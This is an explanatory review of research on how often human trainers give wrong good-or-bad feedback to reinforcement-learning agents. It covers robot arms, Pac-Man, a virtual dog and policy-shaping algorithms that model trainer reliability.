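# How often people give wrong feedback when they train robots and learning agents

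## What counts as a wrong label when a person trains a robot

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person (the trainer) watches a robot or software agent (the learner) act and tells it how it is doing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that scores the learner's actions, and the learner finds out by trial and error which actions score best. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the interactive version as one in which a person adjusts parts of that process, either to speed up learning or to fit the learner's behaviour to what the person wants. The trainer may need only two buttons, one for good and one for bad.

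Trainers press the wrong button, react late and disagree about what "good" means. How often this happens matters a great deal because many of the algorithms that learn from this feedback have an explicit parameter for how reliable a single press is.

### The training loop

Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, used a robot arm that holds a plastic cup upside down near a Sphero, a small ball-shaped robot that stays still. The arm's task is to put the cup down over the ball.

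The state is the learner's description of its present situation, which here is the position of the arm's hand and its distance from the ball. An action is something the learner can do next. The arm has five actions: move left, right, forward or backward, or put the cup down. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is the designer's score, which for this arm is +100 for a catch, −100 for a failed attempt and −1 for every step. Evaluative feedback comes from the trainer, who presses one button on a game controller for good, another for bad, or neither, which is called silence.

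In a live session the arm reads its state, picks a move and makes it, which takes a little over a second. The trainer presses good, bad or nothing. The learner then revises its opinion of that move in that state, and the next round begins. (In the study itself the arm replayed recorded runs while people marked them, but the moves and buttons were the same.)

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives an update rule for a virtual dog that shows what one label does. For each state, the learner stores the probability that each action is correct. After a label, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the trainer would have given that label if that action were correct, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The calculation requires an error rate, ε, which is the probability that a trainer misjudges whether an action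 was correct.

Suppose the arm used this rule with ε set to 0.1, and its five actions started at 20% each. If moving left is correct and the trainer marks it good, its probability rises to 69%. If the trainer marks it bad by mistake, its probability drops below 3% and the four wrong moves rise to 24% each. The learner always takes the action it rates highest, so it then tries the wrong moves, and it needs a correct "bad" on all four before moving left is level with them again. With ε set to 0.3, the same mistake would lower moving left only to about 10%, but a correct "good" would raise it only to 37%. Knowing how often trainers actually give wrong labels therefore helps a designer choose ε.

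### Three standards for a correct label

A label can only be wrong by comparison with something, and researchers have used three different things.

The most common standard for judging a label is a reference policy, which the researchers treat as correct. In a simple task, they can write this policy down. For example, the virtual dog should run to whichever side of the screen a rat is coming from. For the robot arm, Huang and colleagues took the policy from a fully trained model that caught the ball in 90% of 30 consecutive attempts, so the reference itself was evidently imperfect. Policy shaping, a well-known family of algorithms, represents the same comparison with a parameter C, called consistency, which is the probability that a label agrees with the correct policy (roughly 1 minus ε).

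Another option is to compare a trainer's labels for the same behavior at two different times. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed online workers the same 100 clips of a robot twice without telling them. Workers with good and bad buttons repeated their own label 76.3% of the time. This share, called self-agreement, can be measured without a reference policy.

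Researchers can also compare trainers with each other. Yu and colleagues found that the average trainer who labeled clips as good or bad differed significantly from 58.1% of the others. Their test compared each person's overall mix of good and bad labels, so the figure is not the share of clips on which two people disagreed.

The invented labels below show how much the standards can differ. Ana watches ten clips of the arm twice, and Ben watches them once.

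| Clip | Reference policy | Ana, first viewing | Ana, second viewing | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | good | good |
| 2 | good | good | good | bad |
| 3 | bad | good | good | bad |
| 4 | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 5 | good | good | bad | good |
| 6 | bad | bad | bad | good |
| 7 | good | good | good | good |
| 8 | bad | good | good | good |
| 9 | good | good | good | bad |
| 10 | bad | bad | bad | bad |

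Ana's first set of labels, ten button presses, conflicts with the reference policy on clips 3 and 8, a rate of 20%. The same labels conflict with her own second set only on clip 5 (10%) and with Ben's on clips 2, 3, 6 and 9 (40%).

Someone who gives opposite labels to identical clips must be wrong one of those times by any fixed standard, so a trainer's average error rate over the two viewings is at least half the rate of self-contradiction. But a low rate of self-contradiction doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because a trainer can repeat the same wrong label. Ana marked clips 3 and 8 good both times, and a trainer could in principle label every clip the same way twice and be wrong about all of them.

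### Four things that look like a wrong label

Suppose a robot arm moves left and the trainer presses "good", but the move is bad according to the reference policy. This mismatch could have at least four different causes.

The trainer may have misjudged the move. For example, the ball may be slightly to the right of the cup but look slightly to the left from where the trainer sits. Some of the robotics papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed report that people struggle to judge very subtle movements. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* lists confusion and poor knowledge among the causes of inaccurate advice, along with noise and malice. Strictly speaking, ε is supposed to measure misjudgement.

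A trainer can also judge an action correctly but press the wrong button or press at the wrong time. One of the people who trained Loftin and colleagues' virtual dog wrote of "hitting the wrong buttons", and another wrote that "my timing was off on the reward and punishment". Bad timing is the worse problem, because it can turn a correct judgement of one action into a wrong label on the next. Deciding which past action a piece of feedback refers to is called credit assignment. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that some delay is unavoidable and that the trainer may have meant the feedback for a whole sequence of actions. Experimenters can design their studies to reduce these errors. Loftin and colleagues counted only the last press in each round, so a trainer could correct a slip straight away. Yu and colleagues' web page waited for a click before it showed the next clip, so no press could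 come too late.

The trainer may also be right by a different standard from the researcher's. If the ball lies ahead of the cup and to its left, moving forward and moving left both bring the cup closer. But Huang and colleagues counted "good" as correct only when the arm made the one move their trained model would have chosen, so a trainer who approved of the other sensible move was counted as wrong. They suggest that their trainers fell short of the model "likely because people had their own teaching criteria and objectives". Georgiou, Wang and colleagues found much the same with numerical scores in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*. In their study, 36 people watched a robot fail at a card game and gave the same failures different scores, mostly for defensible reasons.

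Finally, the press may be a deliberate signal that means something else. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. Many of them rewarded an empty bowl on a shelf, though the robot had done nothing with it. The reward seems to have been a hint about what to pick up next. Other trainers are more lenient at first. One of Huang and colleagues' participants explained, "initially I would tolerate wrong catch actions", and became stricter as the robot improved. Thomaz and colleagues complained that most earlier work assumed that people "will correctly communicate feedback as expected by the algorithm".

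Comparing labels with a reference policy counts all four together. Asking a trainer for the same labels twice mostly detects slips and wavering judgement, and it misses misjudgements, personal standards and hinting that stay consistent. Comparing trainers is a good way to find differences in standards, but it doesn't show whose standard to use. None of the three methods can separate a mistake from a message without further evidence, such as an interview or a case like the empty bowl, where the ordinary reading of the label makes no sense.

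### Which actions to count

A trainer's error rate depends on whether the denominator includes actions that received no feedback. Loftin and colleagues divided only by the actions that received explicit feedback, reasoning that nobody can know whether a silent trainer had made a mistake. Huang and colleagues divided by all actions, so a missing label lowers a trainer's accuracy as much as a wrong one. About half of Huang and colleagues' 22 trainers left some actions unlabeled, so the choice matters in practice.

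If Ana had pressed nothing on clips 1, 4, 7 and 10 in her first viewing, she would have given six labels, two of them wrong. Her error rate would be 33% by Loftin and colleagues' method. Her accuracy would be 40% by Huang and colleagues' method, which a careless reader might turn into an error rate of 60%. If she had instead pressed nothing on clips 3 and 8, the two she got wrong, her accuracy would be 80% and her error rate zero, so a trainer who skips the hard cases looks very good when only explicit labels count.

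People do not stay silent at random. Many trainers reward what they like and ignore what they don't, a habit that Loftin and colleagues call a reward-focused strategy. Silence from such a trainer is itself a mild "bad", and a learner that accounts for this can use it. The strategy also makes the share of explicit labels that are wrong depend on how well the learner performs. Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in ten, rewards 90% of the actions she believes are correct and punishes only 10% of those she believes are wrong. On Loftin and colleagues' model of feedback, about 2% of her explicit labels will be wrong if nine in ten of the learner's actions are correct, and about 34% if only one in ten is correct. Since learners usually start out bad and improve, the same trainer can appear to become far more accurate within a single session, even if she misjudges actions at the same rate throughout.

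### Measured rates and assumed ones

Few studies have measured how often human trainers give wrong labels. Many researchers test their algorithms with an oracle, a simulated trainer that labels actions by comparing them with a reference policy. Huang and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on robot learning and found that 13 used oracles, including three that involved no human trainers. Most of the 13 used a single oracle that never made a mistake, and one added an imperfect oracle with an error rate of 32.7% to stand in for a non-expert. For algorithms that learn from people's preferences between behaviours, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

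When simulated trainers make mistakes, the researcher usually sets the mistake rate. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) varied the rate to find where learning failed. With feedback on every step, the learner mastered both test tasks as long as the rate stayed below 0.5, the point at which good-or-bad labels are no better than random. This result shows how many mistakes the algorithm can tolerate, but not how often people make them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also simulates good-or-bad feedback with fixed mistake rates, of 0.10 and 0.20, in a scheme adapted from an earlier benchmark.

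Fewer studies count real mistakes. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning compared clips of a simulated robot, and 10.8% or 12.8% of their preferences were wrong, depending on the interface. Such a small, expert group may not represent other trainers, and choosing the better of several clips is a different task from marking one action good or bad. For good-or-bad labels, Loftin and colleagues estimated average error rates of 8.5% among volunteers and 3.4% in one group of paid online workers, counting only the actions that people chose to label.

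## Policy shaping: an assumed error rate, then 26 human trainers

Loftin and colleagues estimated their trainers' error rates from data, whereas policy shaping starts with a guess. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and an algorithm called Advise, which has a single setting for the trainer, the consistency C. The designer chooses C before the trainer gives any feedback. Two years later, 26 people supplied the labels in place of a simulated trainer, but the designers still had to guess C.

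### How Advise turns labels into a policy

Before Advise, researchers usually converted feedback into reward. "Right" might become +1 and "wrong" −1, and the learner would add those points to the task's own reward. Griffith and colleagues thought this was a poor fit because a trainer who says "yes, that's right" hasn't given a number, so designers ended up tuning the conversion by hand for each task. Advise instead treats the label as a statement about the policy, namely whether the action is correct in that state.

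Trainers contradict themselves, so the learner keeps a running tally for each action in each state. The tally, Δ, is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The learner then works out the probability that the action is correct:

P(correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.7, one net "right" gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70, and three give 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93. The table shows the same calculation for other values of C.

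| Net labels (Δ) | C = 0.5 | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

Each net label multiplies the odds that the action is correct by C / (1 − C). When C is 0.7, that factor is about 2.3. At 0.5 it is 1, so labels from a trainer who is flipping a coin never change the probability. Below 0.5 the factor is less than 1, and a "right" counts against the action. A trainer who is always wrong is therefore as useful as one who is always right, provided that the learner has the correct C.

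Only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten "rights" and nine "wrongs" have the same effect as a single "right". If C were 0.9, a record of ten against nine would be extremely unlikely, but a learner with a fixed C cannot use that record as evidence that C is wrong.

The learner also estimates the probability that each action is best from the rewards it collects. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities, action by action, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction, and the learner's own estimates are 40% for up, 30% for left, 20% for right and 10% for down. The trainer has given left three more "rights" than "wrongs" and hasn't commented on the others. If C is 0.7, left is multiplied by 0.93 and the others by 0.5, so after rescaling, left rises to 44% and up falls to 32%. If C were 0.5, all four multipliers would be 0.5 and the learner's own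 percentages would stay the same.

That calculation allows any number of actions to be correct. Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version in their experiments, which assumes that each state has exactly one correct action, so a "right" label for left is also evidence against the other three actions. The same three labels would then raise left's probability to 84%. The stricter version gets more information from each label, but many tasks violate its assumption.

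Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the trainer knows the right answer, and that errors occur only between what she means and what the learner receives. C therefore covers slips of the finger and garbled signals. But the arithmetic is the same if the trainer is mistaken, so anyone who uses Advise with people has to include misjudgement in C as well.

### The 2013 tests used no people

In their 2013 experiments, Griffith and colleagues used an oracle instead of human trainers so that they could set exactly how often it gave a label and how often the label was right. They built it by marking the best action in every state by hand. The two games were Pac-Man, on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and a ghost, and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a four-by-four grid of cars and water hazards.

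Some states had two equally good actions. Griffith and colleagues wanted only one correct action per state, so they took 10 points off the reward for each extra one. The oracle's standard was true only because of this change to the game, and a human trainer would have no way of knowing about the penalty.

The scores below give the learner's total reward over 300 games as a share of the most it could have earned, relative to the same learner without feedback. Zero means that the feedback made no difference. (The published table prints the settings for the 10% row and the 0.55 row the wrong way round, as the paper's graphs and discussion make clear.)

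| Actions labelled | C | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

With labels that were right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, Advise did about as well as it would have without feedback. Three rival methods, which convert labels into reward values, did worse than they would have without feedback, scoring −0.33, −0.47 and −2.87 on the same Pac-Man labels. But the comparison favored Advise, which was given the oracle's true C, while the rivals kept settings that the researchers had tuned on perfect feedback.

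The drop from 0.77 to 0.13 in Pac-Man doesn't reflect mistakes alone, because the oracle with a C of 0.8 also gave no feedback half the time.

Nobody knows C for real trainers, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values. The oracle labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time. A learner with C set to 0.55 did about as well as one without feedback, because it barely used the labels. In both games, a learner with C set to 1.0 learned faster than one with the correct value.

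They still warned against overestimating C, especially when labels are rare. In the formula, if C is 1.0, one mistaken "wrong" reduces an action's probability to zero. The learner never tries the action again, so the trainer can never correct the label. They advised choosing a value slightly above the true one, which is hard to do without knowing the true one. They suggested that later work estimate C while the person is training, since a fixed value might not be good enough for real people.

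### Twenty-six people judge the same games

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the oracle with 26 volunteers from a campus community. Each played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised labelling one video. The researchers excluded the practice labels from the results.

Everyone then judged the same two five-minute videos of games the researchers had played. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move while the trainer pressed "c" for a correct action, "b" for a bad one, or nothing. This pause prevents many timing errors. Because all the trainers judged the same moves, none of them could give more accurate labels just by watching a better player.

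After the practice video, the researchers had split the trainers into two groups of 13, balanced for skill at the game, amount of feedback and amount of positive feedback. Once everyone had judged the two videos, the researchers told them that the study was really about silence and gave each group new instructions. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake. These trainers were to press "b" whenever it could have done better, and "c" only when they were sure it had made the best move. They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. These trainers were to press "c" for reasonably good moves and "b" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that they wouldn't look familiar.

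The mirrored repeats are not a good test of whether trainers agreed with themselves, because the instructions changed between the two viewings and a different label the second time might only reflect the new rules. Cederborg and colleagues also report only how well a learner did with each set of labels. The open-ended instructions came first for everybody, so practice or boredom could explain some of the difference between conditions.

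For each set of labels, a learner repeatedly played 1,000 games with all the labels available from the start. It used the version of the formula that allows several correct actions, with C set to 0.7. Cederborg and colleagues describe feedback of that quality as "significantly flawed, but still useful". They chose the value rather than deriving it from the trainers' labels, so the study doesn't measure the 26 trainers' error rate. It does report their rate of silence, which averaged 30%.

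Any learner eventually masters these two boards, so the score is averaged over all 1,000 games to measure how quickly the labels helped. A win adds 500 points, a pellet adds 10, and each step subtracts 1.

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 ± 2.29 | 354 ± 7.17 |
| Oracle | 444 ± 1.98 | 372 ± 5.33 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 ± 1.08 | 413 ± 3.99 |
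| People, told that silence means good | 447 ± 1.76 | 371 ± 5.32 |
| People, told that silence means bad | 459 ± 1.77 | 410 ± 5.56 |

The oracle's labels added 18 points on each board, while the open-ended human labels added 36 on one and 59 on the other. Cederborg and colleagues had predicted that people's labels would be good, but not as good as the oracle's.

The margins of error are too narrow for a claim about people in general. They come from treating 780 learning runs as independent, but there were 30 runs for each of the 26 trainers, and runs that share one person's labels resemble each other. I wouldn't expect wider margins to erase the gap on board 3, because it is large, but a table of each trainer's average would have been more informative.

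### Why people beat the oracle

The oracle in this study was a program trained until it always won, and its own policy served as the reference policy. Cederborg and colleagues found that it had labelled some moves "bad" even though they were part of another way of winning. Its labels were correct when there was only one way to escape the ghost. In other situations, they discouraged the learner from good play, whereas a person could approve of several strategies.

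Counting every disagreement with this oracle as an error would have counted some correct feedback as wrong. Suppose a video shows 100 moves, of which 60 match the oracle's policy, 20 are equally good alternatives and 20 are blunders. A trainer who judges every move correctly will still disagree with the oracle about the 20 alternatives, so her measured error rate will be 20%.

In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) mention some shortcomings of human feedback in this setting: people pressed the wrong button by accident, looked away from the screen, or tried to judge moves they imagined Pac-Man making next. The learner still learned more from the human labels than from the oracle's.

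The oracle had labels only for moves it had encountered in its own practice, and it gave none for the rest. Cederborg and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If it was much more than 30% of the time, people may have done better than the oracle partly because they gave more labels.

Simulated trainers can differ from people in other ways. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* includes a study in which eight people rated stretches of a learner's behaviour. Unlike the simulated trainers, they often gave different ratings to stretches that had earned similar scores in the task.

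### What silence was worth

Cederborg and colleagues also took the labels from the open-ended condition and changed only how the learner treated the missing 30%. Treating silence as "good" improved learning on both boards. It even helped with labels from the trainers who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

Cederborg and colleagues were cautious about concluding that people stay silent when they are satisfied, because they had run a check. They gave one learner a "good" for every move in the videos and another a "bad" for every move, and the first did significantly better. The researchers had played those games themselves and won some of them, whereas a random player almost always dies. A learner that copies any move from the videos therefore has an advantage over one that tries moves at random, whatever the trainer meant by her silence.

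In a live session, the learner performs badly at first, so the same rule could encourage its mistakes. A learner would need the opposite rule for Loftin and colleagues' reward-focused trainers, whose silence means mild disapproval.

The instructions had a clearer effect. When trainers were told that silence meant "good", their labels led to about the same scores as the oracle's (447 against 444 on one board, 371 against 372 on the other). One possible reason is that they had to press "b" whenever Pac-Man could have done better. A trainer who follows that rule may mark decent moves as bad, much as the oracle did. Another possible reason is that they had less need to press "c" for ordinary good moves, so the learner received less encouragement. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

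### When a narrower trainer teaches faster

If people won because they approved of every good strategy, approving of more good strategies should help in other tasks. Some of the same researchers tested this in 2016 and found that whether it helped depended on the task.

Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, first asked whether people approve of every action that works. Ten graduate students judged a learner on a small grid with two equally short routes to a goal, one of which ran past a row of pits. In interviews, six said they had preferred the safe route, and one reason given was that it was "less dangerous". The other four had no preference, and one said, "I wanted the agent to know more than one path". On a similar grid without pits, nobody had a preference. So on the grid with pits, two trainers could give opposite labels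 to the same first step and both have a good reason.

The researchers then replaced the students with oracles that followed different strategies. One approved of both routes, one only of the safe route, and one only of the risky route. Each labelled 30% of actions. They never approved of a suboptimal action, though the learner was set up as if an optimal action would get a "good" only 70% of the time.

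The safe-route oracle taught fastest, and the risky-route oracle taught faster than the one that approved of both routes. The learner's average reward became statistically indistinguishable from the best possible after 109 games with the risky-route oracle, compared with 177 games with the oracle that approved of both. Sahni and colleagues think that a trainer who approves of only one route helps because the learner has less to explore.

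Only one state on this grid has two correct actions. By the standard that accepts both routes, the risky-route oracle therefore mislabeled just one action in one state, and that "error" made it the better trainer. An error rate can't show this, because it counts every wrong label as equally harmful.

When Sahni and colleagues varied the task, the narrower oracles kept their advantage in only some versions. They built larger grids in which 57 states had two correct actions each, which makes 2^57 optimal policies. On the grid with pits, an oracle that approved only a safe route still did better than the most generous oracle, which approved every correct action. Without pits, the generous oracle did slightly better than the others, and an oracle that labelled only a single path was the slowest. When the learner started each game on a random square of the large pit grid, the generous oracle beat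 both narrow ones, because the learner had to know what to do everywhere. Making the learner's moves slightly random on the large grid without pits didn't change the ranking.

In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study, the ghost turned at random when it had a choice, so Pac-Man met a wide range of situations. This arguably favours a trainer who approves of anything that works. But Sahni and colleagues point out that the human trainers may instead have been guiding the learner towards strategies that were easier to learn, and that the study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

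### Trainers who repeat the same mistake

The formula multiplies by C once for every label, which is valid only if the labels are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this is an approximation, because a trainer who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

Suppose a trainer is right about 70% of actions but always gives the same action the same label. If she labels an action "right" three times, the probability that it is correct is still 0.70, because the repeated labels add no information. The formula gives 0.93, and asking her again makes the learner even more overconfident.

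Griffith and colleagues argued that, given enough time, any C other than 0.5 would give the learner enough information to find the best policy. This holds if the trainer's mistakes are random, because they eventually cancel out. A trainer who never revises a mistaken opinion will keep giving the same wrong label, and the learner can then discover the mistake only from its own rewards.

Yu and colleagues' figures for repeated clips allow a rough check. If trainers were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would give identical clips the same label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Yu and colleagues' workers did so 76.3% of the time, so they were more accurate than 70%, tended to repeat their mistakes, or both. They were judging a different robot on a different task, so this is weak evidence about the Pac-Man trainers, but it suggests that C = 0.7 and full independence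 are unlikely to both be true.

Other evidence suggests that trainers' mistakes vary. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected live feedback from 50 people on three games and found that the same person often gave very different scores to moments that looked nearly identical. Delay could explain some of this, since a score may refer to what happened a second or two earlier, but the scores don't look like those of a trainer with fixed opinions about each state.

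In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) started from the repeated mistakes. Their example is a person who doesn't understand how far a robot arm's joints can bend. Her labels are correct for most positions, but near the joint limits she keeps approving a short path that the arm can't safely take. A single C averages her accuracy over the two regions, so it is wrong for both.

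Their algorithm, REPaIR, checks each label against the rewards the learner earned. For every labelled action, the learner stores the highest total reward of any run that included it. It then scales that total from 0 (the lowest total in its memory) to 1 (the highest). The trust score is the scaled total for a "good" label and 1 minus the scaled total for a "bad" label. The learner keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

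For example, suppose the totals range from −20 to 90 and the trainer has marked three actions "bad". The first was once part of the 90-point run, so its label has a trust of 0 and the learner changes it to "good". The best run that included the second action scored 68, which gives its label a trust of 0.2. For the third, the best run scored 35, which gives a trust of 0.5. With the thresholds that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used for policy shaping in simulation (0.05 and 0.35), the learner would throw out the second label and keep the third.

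They tested this in a simulated sorting task, in which the learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They made the labels correct in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong in the rest. They then compared policy shaping with REPaIR, at a fixed C of 0.8, to ordinary policy shaping at ten values of C. When the labels were correct in 40% of states, REPaIR did better than all ten. With perfect labels, it did better than six and worse than three. When the labels were correct in at least 60% of states, it also did better than a learner that got no feedback.

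The repair depends on a correct reward function. If the reward function is misleading, the learner will change good labels into bad ones.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also ran REPaIR on a real robot arm, which learned to grasp a cup on a table. Instead of people, a camera system gave the feedback. It located the cup and gave positive feedback whenever the gripper moved closer. The gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of positions and partly in another 12.5%, so the system made the same kinds of mistake in the same places. The arm collected more reward with REPaIR (1788) than with ordinary policy shaping at a C of 0.8 (1680) or 0.2 (1027), but with five runs each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). The camera's mistakes are a fair model of errors that depend on the state, but this test can't show whether people's errors also depend on it.

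Repeated mistakes pose a further problem when the states are continuous, like the angles of a robot's joints, because the learner almost never meets exactly the same state twice and so can't build up a tally for each one. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the tally with a neural network that predicts from nearby labels whether an action is correct. The network's training uses C, so a label from a trainer with a lower C affects the prediction less.

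Wei and colleagues used a simulated two-jointed arm and another oracle, which approved any action whose estimated value was within 2.5% of the best. This tolerance avoids some of the problems that Cederborg and colleagues had found. The oracle's labels were correct 100%, 75% or 60% of the time, and the learner was given the true figure as its C. With the best settings, it collected about 35%, 15% and 6% more reward than a learner without feedback, though the 6% gain was not significant. Wei and colleagues flipped labels at random across all states, whereas a person who misjudges one region of the arm's movement would give the network many wrong labels that agree with each other, which would make the errors harder to detect.

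### Estimating C during training

Several later algorithms estimate C from the labels as they come in instead of assuming a value. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) describes an early version that handles several trainers at once. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez developed it further in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021).

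The learner doesn't know which labels are accurate, so it compares them with what it has learned from its own rewards. Suppose it estimates a 90% probability that moving left is best, and the trainer has marked that move "right" four times and "wrong" once. Each "right" then has a 90% chance of being accurate and the "wrong" has a 10% chance, so the first estimate of C is (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 5, or 0.74. The learner uses that C to revise its estimate of the move, recalculates C, and repeats until the values stop changing. It then averages the results over the states and actions it encounters.

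This can go badly wrong early in training. An untrained learner with four possible moves gives each a 25% chance, and the same five labels would make the first estimate of the trainer's accuracy 0.35, worse than a coin flip. Yamagata and colleagues therefore give more weight to states in which the learner has larger reward estimates and more labels.

They tested the method on Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates all settled close to the true values. Once the learner had estimated C, a trainer who was usually wrong, with a C of 0.2, helped about as much as one with a C of 0.8, as the formula predicts. When Yamagata and colleagues instead fixed C at 0.8 for less reliable trainers, learning suffered severely.

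This method uses the learner's own policy as the reference policy. The formula assumes one correct action per state, so a person who also approves of another way to win will again look less reliable than she is. When the estimate is low, Yamagata and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the system should check whether the trainer needs more instruction or the reward function needs changing.

A trainer whose standards rise as the learner improves would also look unreliable. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to reward improvement over the learner's current ability, so the correct label for an action may change during a session. Yamagata and colleagues let old estimates of C fade, but they leave for later work a separate C for each group of states, which would detect a trainer who is unreliable only in certain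 situations.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single estimate of C with a range of plausible values, which matters most when a trainer has given only a few labels. In Pac-Man, they compared learners that estimated C with learners that fixed it at 0.8, when the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The learners that estimated C did well at every true value, and those that fixed it did poorly whenever 0.8 was wrong. The best result came from fixing C at 0.8 when that was the true value, so a designer who has a good measurement of C can still gain by using it.

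Erskine and colleagues also had the learner ask for labels only on the actions it was least sure about. With four simulated trainers whose accuracies were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, this worked better than asking at random in Pac-Man and made almost no difference in a taxi game. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, it kept one virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range 88.6% of the time during training, against 80.4% with random questions and 60.6% without feedback. The simulated trainers were equally accurate on all questions. People may be less accurate on the ones the learner selects, since an action it is unsure about could well be hard for the trainer to judge too. Erskine and colleagues have not yet collected labels from people.

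Some recent work on robots drops the reliability score. In *GAINS* (2026), a person watches a robot arm and takes over the controls when she thinks it necessary. She may step in on one occasion but not on another that looks the same, so the outcomes of a single action can form separate clusters that an average wouldn't describe. The learner therefore estimates the whole distribution of outcomes. The model also lets the chance that she intervenes depend on the robot's current observations and what has happened so far, so it doesn't require her to be equally consistent in every situation.

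## Training a virtual dog: wrong feedback counted directly

Loftin and colleagues counted trainers' mistakes directly, whereas the Pac-Man studies had to rely on a guess about how reliable trainers were. They asked people to train a virtual dog in a task so simple that one move was always clearly correct, then checked people's labels against that move. On average, 8.5% of the volunteers' labels were wrong, compared with 3.4% for paid online workers.

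The two groups also differed in when they stayed silent, which learning algorithms they trained and which sessions the researchers kept. All three can change the measured rate of wrong feedback, so the gap between the groups doesn't by itself show that the paid workers were more than twice as accurate.

### The task and the trainers

The dog stands in the middle of a field. Every two seconds, a rat appears at one of three points along one of the four edges, so there are 12 possible situations. The dog can run up, down, left or right. If it runs towards the rat's edge, it chases the rat away. Otherwise, the rat gets into the field. The trainer uses the keyboard to reward or punish the dog, or does nothing. The dog's moves don't affect where the next rat appears, so the trainer never has to consider a move's later consequences.

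The reference policy is to run towards the rat. The learner starts without this rule and treats even the three points on the left edge as unrelated, so it has to learn 12 separate answers. A dog that moves at random will be right a quarter of the time.

Each session began with an untrained dog and ended when the trainer pressed a button. The researchers told trainers to press it when the dog had learned the task well enough or when they thought it wouldn't learn any more.

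Loftin and colleagues ran two studies with volunteers from a game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online communities for dog trainers, one of them a Facebook group about positive reinforcement. They then ran eight studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The 3.4% comes from the first of these eight, in which workers trained either the dog or a robot that chased batteries. The workers earned 25 cents, plus another 25 cents if the learner got at least 90% of the situations right.

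Many people are missing from the results because the researchers kept a session only if the trainer had pressed the button to end it. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues reported in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that 71 of 126 people finished at least one session in the first volunteer study. In the second, 26 of 43 did. That makes 97 people, though the journal paper also gives a total of 105. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers also dropped sessions in which the learner never got half of the situations right, to exclude workers who did as little as possible for their pay.

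### One wrong label in 12, or one in 29

The two error rates first appeared in *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues. The average ε was 0.085 (about one wrong label in 12) for the two volunteer studies combined and 0.034 (about one in 29) for the first Mechanical Turk study.

The two trainers who mentioned wrong buttons and bad timing both said this happened "at first". The error rate may therefore have fallen with practice, but an average over whole sessions can't show that. Loftin and colleagues suggest that a clearer interface and more practice would reduce the errors.

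Neither of these trainers described misjudging a move, and an attentive trainer seems unlikely to, because when the rat comes from the left, the dog either runs left or doesn't. So although ε is defined as the chance of a misjudgement, here it probably measures mostly slips and bad timing. A trainer who has to judge whether a robot's gripper is a centimetre too far to the right can make the same slips and also misjudge its position, so I would expect higher rates of wrong feedback in harder tasks.

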